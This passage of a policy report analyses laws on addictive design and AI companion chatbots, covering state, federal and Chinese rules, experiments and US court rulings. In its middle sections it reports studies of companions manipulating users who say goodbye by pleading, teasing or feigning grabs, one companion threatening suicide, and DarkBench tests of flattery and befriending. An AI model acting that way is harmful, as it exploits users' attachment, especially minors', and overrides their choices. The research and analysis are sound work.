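CCIA asked Hochul to veto the bill. It argued that companies can't objectively tell when a reply is flattery or simulates a relationship, and that the restrictions would effectively eliminate adaptive tutoring and special-education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate children (CCIA, 2026). It also predicted that teenagers would move to unregulated foreign companions, and wanted the rules to protect only children under 13.

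Part of this is overstated. The law exempts customer-service bots that stay on their subject, and a tutoring bot can adapt to a pupil's mistakes within a lesson without claiming to be a friend. Lowering the age to 12 would also leave out most teenagers, including the 16-year-old whose suicide Hochul described at the signing. But the objection about tutoring has some merit, because a chatbot that introduces itself as "your maths tutor" may imply a professional relationship. Washington and Oregon both exempt certain educational tools, and New York could have copied those exemptions.

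The restriction on memory is the clearest case of a rule that goes too far. Suppose a 15-year-old tells an assistant on Monday that she has a peanut allergy and asks for a biscuit recipe on Tuesday. The allergy is health information from an earlier session, so the assistant apparently may not use it. It also could not use her dyslexia to choose a clearer explanation. The rule could even make the chatbot less safe. If she mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday, the chatbot should be more careful on Tuesday, but the text has no exception for using the information to protect her.

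The rule has a sensible aim, since a companion that remembers a child's loneliness can bring it up whenever she tries to leave. Hochul presented the law as stopping chatbots from keeping sensitive information about minors' health, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, but the text restricts using the information and doesn't directly forbid keeping it. A better rule would forbid using such information to prolong a conversation or sell something, and allow its use for safety or when the child asks the chatbot to remember.

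It is also hard to define how much warmth a chatbot may show. Washington's legislature acknowledged that companions may offer accessible emotional support. A shy teenager, for example, might value a chatbot that asks how an exam went, but New York forbids that question unless the teenager raises the subject of feelings first. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

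Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group that supports the bill and worked on it, replies that chatbots can quickly turn from a homework helper into a sexualised relationship or a "suicide coach". That is a good reason to cover general-purpose assistants, since a child in distress may not open a separate companion app, but it doesn't explain why an assistant should forget an allergy. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, reports that more than 300 New York mental health practitioners endorsed the bill. Their endorsement is some evidence of the dangers to children, but because it covers the whole bill, it is little evidence for the twelve-hour limit.

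### California's second attempt

California took a different approach in 2026, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the year before. The vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), would have prohibited offering children a companion that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. The word "capable" sets a demanding standard, because few developers can prove that a language model could never produce a particular reply.

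Common Sense Media, which had sponsored that bill, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they halted it after child-safety advocates and other groups objected to its content and the process. The legislature took up the subject instead, and Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

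According to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, California's new chatbot law imposes time limits for minors and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the child's parents. Levy adds that developers must examine how their chatbots could harm children, document what they did to remove those dangers, and have an independent auditor check their work. Gluck told LaCasse that the law also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour.

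Audits suit a product that behaves a little differently each time, because they can examine thousands of conversations and measure how often a model's responses are clingy. They also give companies more say over what counts as an adequate safeguard. OpenAI supported the law and praised it for keeping useful AI tools available, which suggests that the company considers the law workable but doesn't mean the law is weak.

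The alert to parents involves a trade-off. The boy Hochul described had told a chatbot, but not his parents, about his intentions, and an alert might have given them a chance to step in. But some teenagers may stop confiding in a chatbot if they know it will alert their parents, and if a child's distress comes from abuse at home, the alert could go to the abuser.

DanvilleSanRamon reports that Newsom also signed a law on addictive social media features for under-16s and a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for the same age group. The moratorium does not depend on a definition of manipulation, but it also keeps harmless chatbot toys from children.

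### Three federal bills

Representative Becca Balint, a Democrat from Vermont, introduced the Addictive Design Act in July 2026. It would prohibit companies from giving young people access to chatbots with features known to increase addiction, unhealthy attachment or compulsive use. IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) lists the features the bill identifies:

- typing bubbles, the moving dots that suggest someone is writing a reply;
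- avatars;
- storing and using personal information from previous conversations;
- requiring more engagement or payment to continue a conversation;
- allowing conversations to last more than two hours;
- impersonating a real person.

This list of features is like Nebraska's, but with a ban instead of an opt-out. Some items are likely to matter much more than others. Demanding payment just as a child is confiding in a companion directly exploits the child's attachment. Typing bubbles may make software seem slightly more human, but they also show that a reply is on its way, and removing them would not change the conversation. The item on memory has the same problem as New York's rule. The two-hour limit would end the 15-year-old's evening chat at 10 p.m., whether she was talking to a pretend boyfriend or revising chemistry.

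The penalty is up to $5,000 for each affected minor. The bill would also provide $3 million for research and require companies to give data to the researchers it funds, with penalties of up to $10 million for refusing. These research provisions may be the most useful part of the bill, because outsiders have little evidence about which features cause dependence.

The GUARD Act, from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, focuses on the type of product. According to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026), it would restrict companions designed to simulate relationships with minors, require age verification and disclosure, and create criminal penalties for making sexually explicit chatbot content available to children. Under this approach, a company could not avoid the restrictions on companions just by removing a typing bubble, and adding one to a homework assistant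 would not trigger them. Much would depend on proving what a company designed its chatbot to do.

The CHATBOT Act, which senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and disable rewards and push notifications, as Ambrose (2026) explains in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Leaving these choices to parents avoids having to decide which features are addictive for every child, but it helps least where parents are absent or don't understand the settings.

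Critics of regulation disagree about this last bill. Ambrose, writing for ITIF, calls it flawed but approves of its emphasis on parents, and opposes blanket bans, time limits and age checks for all users. She would have parents mark a child's device once so that it signals to apps that the user is underage. That would spare adults from New York's checks, but it would not protect children whose parents never set the signal. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) objects to the federal government prescribing how families supervise teenagers' use of AI. The objection is stronger for a 17-year-old researching a sensitive subject than for a 10-year-old whose chatbot acts as a best friend.

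The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously in April, but as of June the full Senate had not voted on it. Congress does not appear to have passed any of the three bills by early December 2026, and they will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them before then.

### China's draft rules on human-like AI

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on human-like AI interaction services for comment in December 2025. The draft covered services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with users, and many of its protections applied to adults as well as children. A later version may differ from this draft.

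The draft prohibited providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. This prohibition depended on the provider's intention, but other duties applied regardless of it. Providers had to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. After two hours of continuous use, they had to show a pop-up reminding the user to take a break. Emotional companions also had to offer an easy way to exit and stop when the user asked to leave.

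The exit rule is simpler than its American counterparts because a regulator can test whether the service stops without interpreting the tone of its goodbye message. The duty to assess dependence is more troubling. It could identify a case like Anna's months before serious harm, but only if the provider continually analyses the feelings of people who may have confided in the chatbot because they thought nobody was monitoring them.

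## What experiments show about feeds, features and chatbots

ITIF, the think tank that opposes the EU's proposals, argues that addictive design is a made-up category because social media addiction is not a recognised disorder. Patrick Grady, its head of European tech, said in November 2026 that it "cannot be diagnosed". The think tank's comparison with books and television also rests on the claim that the Commission assumes what it needs to prove by defining addictive features through "compulsive" or "excessive" use.

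### What doctors recognise as an addiction

Grady is right about the diagnosis. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) points out that the DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but not social media addiction. Gad el Rab (2026), who supports regulation, also acknowledges in a report for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom that "digital addiction" has no agreed definition or diagnostic criteria.

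Gaming is the main exception. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, the ICD-11, includes gaming disorder. The diagnosis requires that a person has lost control over gaming, put it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continued despite the harm, usually for at least a year and with serious effects on family, work or school. Playing for five hours every Saturday isn't enough for a diagnosis. The DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study.

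Even if there were a recognised disorder, the diagnosis wouldn't show regulators which designs to restrict. A doctor who diagnoses gaming disorder assesses the patient's behaviour, not whether the game's daily rewards caused it. A design can also make a teenager lose an hour of sleep a night without causing a disorder. Most of the laws cover effects short of illness, such as disrupted sleep or an impaired decision. The lack of a recognised diagnosis is a good reason to keep the word "addiction" out of a statute, but a weaker reason not to regulate.

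The charge of begging the question is more serious, because if "excessive" just means more than legislators like, any popular product could qualify. Researchers can avoid this by measuring loss of control separately from time, for example by comparing how long people say in advance they want to spend on an app with how long they actually spend. They can also check for harm, such as greater loneliness. But many studies of design do neither and report only that people stayed longer.

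### Paying to be locked out

In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The experiment tested for habit formation, where using something today makes a person use it more later, and for self-control problems, where people use something more than they planned. Economists define addiction as the combination of the two.

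To test for habits, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. If the payments had been the only reason for the drop, use should have returned to normal as soon as they stopped.

To test self-control, the researchers let some participants set their own daily limits, which blocked an app once its time ran out. Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, yet 89% did it, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they were happy with how long they used the apps.

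This test answers Grady well because it doesn't assume that any particular amount of use is too much. A researcher could also run it on books. If readers paid for a lamp that switched itself off at midnight, comparing novels with social media would be fair. In the same experiment's survey, people also reported self-control problems with exercise, diet and saving money. This shows that such problems are not unique to social media, but it doesn't make the measurement circular.

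The best-known result is that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate comes from an economic model fitted to the experiment's results. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, less than half as much. Some gap is expected, because people could set loose limits and tended to underestimate their future use. The rest depends on the model's assumptions. The total also includes time in web browsers, which people use for much besides social media.

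The effect varies widely between people. By the model's estimate, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Allcott and colleagues conclude that tools people can adjust for themselves may suit the problem better than uniform restrictions. However, their own tool guided people through setting limits, and they expect that a bare settings menu would have had less effect. That is another reason the EU's proposed off switch may have less effect than the tool they tested.

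The evidence of harm is much weaker. Paying people to cut back improved an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction. Neither the payments nor the limits had a statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

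People can also overuse a product and still benefit from it. The researchers estimate that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year, while individual platforms give them benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion each.

For the purposes of the laws, the experiment is good evidence of impaired choice but weak evidence about design. Someone who wants to be locked out of Instagram may have trouble with endless scrolling, notifications or friends' photographs, and the experiment can't separate these. It also predates the spread of short-video feeds, and its participants were adults with an average age of 34, whereas many of the laws protect only minors. The results were similar for participants under 30. The researchers suspect that teenagers have more trouble stopping, and that may well be true, but the experiment didn't test them.

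### Changing one part of a feed

In a separate trial, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the normal ranked feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US presidential election. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that these users spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. The users also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change detectably.

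The result supports an assumption behind the New York and California laws, that ranked feeds keep people on a platform longer. It doesn't show whether the extra time was unwanted. People may have left the chronological feed sooner because it was duller. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of using personal data, which is what those laws regulate. That would have required a third group whose feed ranked posts by general popularity. If that group had stayed as long as the users with personalised feeds, New York's definition would target the use of personal data even though ranking without it kept people on the platform just as long.

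*WatchLens* (2026) describes a more controlled test on a video site. The researchers kept the home feed, the pool of videos and the interface the same, and changed only how the site chose recommendations on the page where people watch a video. Recommendations based on similarity led to longer sessions, and total watch time changed the most. This design lets the researchers attribute the longer viewing to the recommendations, which most research on whole platforms can't do. Like the chronological-feed trial, the test measured how long people watched but not whether they had wanted to stop.

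In an experiment Brennan Schaffner and colleagues reported in 2025, 76 American Netflix users watched less each day, and in shorter sessions, with autoplay switched off. The participants disagreed about whether the feature's effects outweighed its benefits. A regulator could use this study to show that autoplay prolongs viewing, but would need other evidence to show that viewers are worse off.

Two experiments with browser extensions illustrate why time spent is a poor measure of addictiveness on its own. In *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) studied 1,810 Facebook users and found that hiding 82% of the ads increased time on the platform by 6%. Few people would say that hiding ads made Facebook more addictive, but the change could fall under Nebraska's general definition of a design feature, which covers anything that increases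 use.

In the other experiment, hiding toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks reduced the time people spent there instead of increasing it, according to *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*. A survey experiment suggested that toxicity makes people curious, and that higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean higher welfare. So a change that most users would welcome can either lengthen or shorten their visits.

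Allcott and colleagues suggest a better way to separate addictive features from engaging ones. They call a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A platform could test this by switching off autoplay for 1,000 randomly chosen users for a month, then requiring each of them to choose a setting for the next month. Everyone would have to choose because otherwise many would leave the setting as they found it. If viewing fell and 700 users chose to keep autoplay off, it had probably been making many of them watch more than they wanted to. If 700 chose to turn it back on, they probably just liked it.

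### How companions respond to a goodbye

Researchers can often see when a person decides to end a conversation with a chatbot, because some people say goodbye, which they don't do with a video feed. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in between 12% and 23% of conversations in three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

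The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two coders judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a well-being app, had none.

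The often-quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish. The average for all six apps is 31%. The zero for Flourish suggests that a company can make a companion that lets people leave. But the audit can't show whether the other companies planned these replies or their models picked them up in training, so it would be only a starting point for a case under a law that depends on intent.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six scripted replies, chosen at random, one of which was a polite goodbye. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of the six replies, with the polite goodbye worded more plainly, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

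| Companion's reply | Average seconds people stayed | Average messages they sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says a polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Acts surprised that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
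| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer, but not because people enjoyed them. The hint worked by making people curious. In a follow-up experiment, it raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 but left enjoyment unchanged. It worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. Some of the other replies kept people typing by annoying them. In 250 conversations where people had sent at least one more message, 75% of them repeated that they were leaving, and many stayed polite even when the chatbot had pretended to grab them.

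This is some of the most direct evidence of impaired choice in the research on chatbots. However, the researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so some may not have particularly wanted to leave. A stronger experiment would wait until people chose to say goodbye.

The results in the table also raise a problem for the new laws in Washington and Oregon, which restrict companions that feign distress or loneliness when a minor wants to leave. Pleading fits this description best, but it kept people for the shortest time of the five replies and made many of them want to stop using the app. The hint kept them more than twice as long without making them any more likely to want to stop using it. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to drop the pleading but little reason to drop the hint. Washington's separate provision on discouraging breaks might cover the hint, but Oregon's law has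 no equivalent.

The experiment didn't measure harm, and the delays were short. Anna, the hypothetical user, had a companion that pleaded with her to stay every night. If it had used the most effective reply on each of 180 evenings, and each reply had kept her 82 seconds longer, she would have spent about four extra hours with it over six months. Her use grew from 20 minutes a day to three hours, so the pleas alone could not explain the increase unless their effect grew over time.

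A companion's behaviour may well change over a long relationship, which short experiments can't capture. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared some of their chat history. The companions coaxed them to continue talking, claimed to need their care and sometimes made unwanted sexual advances. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The study can't establish how common this is, because it had only 16 volunteers, recruited partly from people who had posted about their relationships online. But it shows that companions on the market can put far more pressure on users than the scripted replies did.

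### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Longer trials have looked for signs of dependence. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's warmth in much the same way as a drug trial varies a dose. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulating emotion or showing a personal interest in the user. They then added some multiple of it, λ, while the model was writing:

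adjusted numbers = original numbers + λ × relationship-seeking direction

The chatbot was warmest at λ = 1, behaved normally at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to four. Users of the warm versions also reported about six points more sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and that gap widened over the month. They became more interested in having an AI companion in future, too.

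Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern researchers associate with dependence. The warm versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people, and warm versions combined with emotional conversations produced one for every 11.

This is evidence of a mild problem with choice, since people's desire for the product no longer matched how much they liked it. It isn't evidence of compulsive use, because the researchers set the length of the sessions, so the trial couldn't show that anyone stayed longer than they meant to. Warmth also had no discernible effect on people's emotional or social health after four weeks, so a case under the EU's AI Act, which requires significant harm, would need much more evidence.

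Attachment was highest when λ was about 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to an estimated λ of about 0.3. A law that forbids only the most extravagant declarations of affection could therefore miss the moderate warmth that produces the most attachment.

The trial also gave some participants a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations. People noticed the memory, but it mostly made little difference to their responses. New York's new law restricts what a chatbot may remember about a minor, but this trial gives little support to the idea that memory itself makes people dependent. Because the trial studied adults for only a month, it can't rule out that effect in teenagers, who might use a companion for years.

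### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with an older model, GPT-4o. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

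People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, a finding that was widely reported. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of use, so the cause could run in the other direction. Someone whose best friend has just moved away may feel lonelier and also talk to a chatbot more. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely, but since everyone used a chatbot, the season or the holidays could have caused the change.

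The comparison between voice and text is more informative. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. After adjusting for time spent, those with the engaging voice were slightly less dependent than those using text, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale. So the version people used most did not make them the most dependent, although the advantage of voice shrank among heavy users. This comparison is imperfect too, because the voice changed how long people talked, so adjusting for time partly undoes the random assignment.

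*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with the games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming, which is some evidence against the idea that companions are especially habit-forming. That result supports ITIF's case, since hardly anyone wants to regulate word games. It also suggests that habit formation alone is a bad legal test, because people form harmless habits too.

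### Two weeks without AI

Unlike these trials, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people who used AI with people who gave it up. The researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to avoid AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers could also see whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from another device.

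The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely relative to the other group and had more in-person contact. A follow-up survey two weeks later still found a difference in loneliness. Time spent working, emotional state and general well-being didn't change significantly.

The loneliness result is small, and there are reasons for caution. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though the results were similar after the researchers corrected for this. Participants also knew which group they were in, so people who had given up AI may have made an extra effort to see friends.

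The study is unusual because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, not company. Some of those who gave it up said they had asked relatives, friends or colleagues for help instead. Someone who wants a recipe can get it from an assistant in ten seconds, or ring their mother and talk for half an hour. An assistant can replace that call without manipulating anyone or prolonging the conversation, and a faster, more helpful assistant might replace more such calls.

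If the effect is real, it harms people without lengthening their use or impairing their choices. Heavier daily users didn't benefit detectably more from the break, though people who had had an account for longer did. A law based on engagement would miss this kind of harm, and a ban on manipulation shouldn't be stretched to cover it, because the assistant did exactly what the user asked. Zhao and colleagues propose designing assistants that encourage people to work together, which seems better than a prohibition, at least until another study confirms the result.

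### Testing the model without the user

Some researchers test chatbots directly, which is quicker and cheaper than following people for a month. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models with 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of behaviour, including flattery, bias towards the developer's own products and attempts to befriend the user. Three of the models judged all the replies, including their own. On average, 48% of the replies contained the behaviour the prompt was meant to provoke.

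The prompts were deliberately adversarial, so that figure doesn't mean that half of ordinary conversations are manipulative. The figure also includes "harmful generation", such as helping with a crime, which few laws would call a dark pattern. The models date from 2024 or earlier and their developers have since replaced them, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

The DarkBench category closest to addictive design is "user retention", which appeared in 77% of replies to the relevant prompts. The name is misleading, because the test involved no users and looked for signs that the chatbot was presenting itself as a friend. It therefore provides no direct evidence of longer use, impaired choice or harm. It is more useful for comparing models. Scores ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B, so developers evidently had some control over this behavior. A test of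 this kind could help a company show that it had taken reasonable measures under Washington's or Oregon's law.

Newer tests are designed to measure effects on people more closely. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes ImpactBench, which uses simulated multi-turn conversations to estimate what happens to the user as well as assess what the model writes. The paper also cites simulations covering more than 157,000 turns that found safety failures linked to depression, addiction and suicide. Simulations can't directly measure harms such as lost sleep or friendships, so these results are best treated as warnings to follow up in studies of real people.

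The same paper reports that people who recognise a manipulative design still say it influences them. If so, telling users that a companion is software, or that its goodbye is a sales technique, won't fully protect them. Developers can use simulations to find and remove manipulative replies before users see them.

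## Free speech, vagueness and defective design in US courts

Most American laws on addictive design face a First Amendment challenge. Companies argue that arranging a feed is protected expression. States reply that it is conduct, which they can regulate much as they regulate car seat design.

If a law restricts expression, a judge reviews it at one of two levels. Intermediate scrutiny applies when the law restricts speech regardless of its content, and the state must show that the law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, applies when the restriction depends on what the speech says, and the state must show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest.

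### NetChoice v. Bonta

The trade association NetChoice sued in November 2024 to stop California's SB 976. Its *Complaint* (2024) compares platforms to editors, cable operators and parade organisers, who all choose which of other people's words to present. The Supreme Court protected such choices in 1974, when it held that Florida couldn't force a newspaper to print a politician's reply to criticism, and in 1995, when it held that Massachusetts couldn't force parade organisers to include a group whose message they rejected. NetChoice also argued that the law is vague, partly because "addictive" is a pejorative word with no clear standard behind it.

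The California Attorney General (2025) answered that NetChoice had misread the law and offered too little evidence that it burdened protected speech. The state argued that intermediate scrutiny should apply at most.

Both sides had to deal with *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about Florida and Texas laws that limited platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The Court treated a platform's enforcement of its own content standards as expression. But it expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", which is close to how California describes the feeds it regulates.

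On 31 December, the day before the law was due to start, Judge Edward Davila issued a preliminary injunction against its limits on notifications and its duty to publish yearly figures on minors, but left most of the law in place (Northern District of California, 2024). California didn't appeal the injunction. NetChoice appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. At the hearing, Judge Ryan Nelson said that addictive algorithms "might be actually worse than a carcinogen", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*.

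The ruling that followed in September 2025 was more cautious. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Nelson (2025) wrote that some personalised feeds may be expressive and others may not be. An algorithm that carries out human editorial directions is more likely to count as speech, while one that only gives users what they appear to want probably doesn't count. The court didn't decide where YouTube's or Instagram's feed falls between the two.

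The court left the feed restriction standing because NetChoice couldn't supply the facts needed for an "as applied" challenge on its members' behalf. Such a challenge concerns particular companies, so the court needed to know how each company's algorithm worked. NetChoice had named six platforms and described only three of them in detail.

NetChoice also made a facial challenge, which attacks the law as a whole. To win, it had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. The court wondered whether the law reached ESPN, Airbnb and chess.com, and found no evidence that would let it make the full comparison. If SB 976 covers 1,000 services, for example, proof that it violates the rights of three would be little evidence that it violates the rights of the other 997.

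EPIC, which filed a brief supporting the law, welcomes this burden in *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) and thinks it will often be almost impossible to meet. That reading of the burden is fair, but a challenge that fails for lack of evidence doesn't establish that the law is constitutional, and a company with detailed evidence about its own feed could still win.

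The court was more definite about vagueness. A law is too vague if it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it sets so few standards that officials can enforce it as they please. Nelson accepted that a bare ban on "addictive" algorithms might fail this test. But SB 976 defines an addictive feed by the data behind it, without relying on the word "addictive". Phrases such as "significant part" may produce close cases, but that doesn't make the law vague.

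NetChoice also argued for strict scrutiny because SB 976 exempts sites where users interact only through sales or consumer reviews, which seems to favour one kind of content. The court called this a close question but sided with California, because the Supreme Court has allowed laws to single out commercial solicitation without treating those laws as content-based.

### Why the court treated like counts differently

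SB 976 also required two default settings for minors that only a parent could change. The court upheld the one that made accounts private, so that only connected users could see a minor's posts. It blocked the one that hid the number of likes and shares on posts in the feed.

The private setting applies equally to a poem, a political speech and a dance video, so the court used intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that minors who can't post publicly have less reason to keep checking for public approval. The court accepted this link as logical without requiring experimental proof.

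A like count is information. Under California's rule, a platform could show a 14-year-old a post and presumably say that other people had reacted to it, but not that 4,200 of them had liked it. Because the rule depended on what the platform said about the post, the court applied strict scrutiny. It found that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging platforms to offer voluntary filters or teaching families how to use them.

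The distinction makes sense as free-speech law, but it fits poorly with the theory of addictive design. A voluntary filter, like the EU's proposed off switch, helps only the children who turn it on. To a designer, visible like counts are also one of the most obvious ways to bring teenagers back to an app, but the restriction on them failed in court because a like count consists of a message.

The same reasoning could threaten part of Nebraska's list, which since July has included visible counts of likes, comments and views. Nebraska is outside the Ninth Circuit, so its courts don't have to follow the ruling. Streaks could raise a milder version of the problem. A rule against displaying "41 days" would restrict information, while a rule against resetting the count or multiplying a player's points would restrict what the app does.

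### The companies return with evidence about their own feeds

The Ninth Circuit had in effect told the companies to sue for themselves, and in November 2025 Meta, Google and TikTok filed similar cases. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) says the company sued because the court had made its participation necessary.

The court denied the companies' motions for a preliminary injunction on 5 August 2026. *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) examines how each feed works. Every company first removes posts that break its rules, then ranks the rest by predicted engagement, using a formula much like the one described earlier.

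Davila treated the two stages differently. When people at Meta decide to exclude hate speech, they make a moral judgment about content, and SB 976 doesn't regulate that decision. At the second stage, in his view, nobody at the company judges the content. The companies said their feeds convey a message along the lines of "we think you will find this interesting". He replied that the user's own history determines what "this" is, so the feed is "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

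The companies pointed out that engineers choose what the algorithm maximises, but Davila held that a decision to maximise engagement isn't a message either. The companies also relied on a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on using data about doctors' prescriptions to market drugs. That case suggests that restricting data can restrict speech, which matters for any law that defines what it covers by the data used. Davila distinguished it because the drug companies already had a sales message, which the data made more persuasive, whereas a personalised feed could contain anything.

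Clay Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, calls the ruling a blow both to platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful material efficiently. He has a point about platforms that mix prediction with editorial aims. In the earlier example, a cooking lesson scored 1.3 and a video of strangers arguing scored 2.1. If the company added one point to every educational video, the lesson would score 2.3 and appear first. The order would then reflect the company's view of what is worth watching, although the viewer's data would still supply most of the lesson's score. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, that feed would have a better claim to protection than one that only maximises viewing time.

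The result is partly sensible because it gives more latitude to a platform that exercises judgment, but it also gives companies a reason to add a token editorial weight to an otherwise unchanged feed. A court could deal with that by asking how often the weight changes what users see.

Teenagers may have a separate First Amendment claim of their own. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supports the companies' challenge, argues that the law violates teenagers' rights by requiring a parent's permission to see recommended posts (Mackey, 2026, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*). The Ninth Circuit had noted that minors can still search for any post or follow its author. That reduces the burden, but a gay teenager in a small town, for example, may not know which authors to look for.

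Later in August, Davila refused to suspend the feed rules during an appeal, finding that the companies hadn't shown irreparable harm (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). In September, the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend the rules. In its reply, California called personalised feeds "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children (quoted in MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

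It also hasn't yet considered age assurance on the merits. In 2025 it found that challenge premature, because California had no rules and the duty wouldn't begin until 1 January 2027. That reason will soon no longer apply.

### Challenges to other state laws

New York's SAFE for Kids Act now faces a similar challenge. On 23 November 2026, NetChoice sued in federal court in Manhattan to block the Act's rules, which take effect on 25 January 2027 (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026). NetChoice argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and making adults give up privacy to keep a personalised feed.

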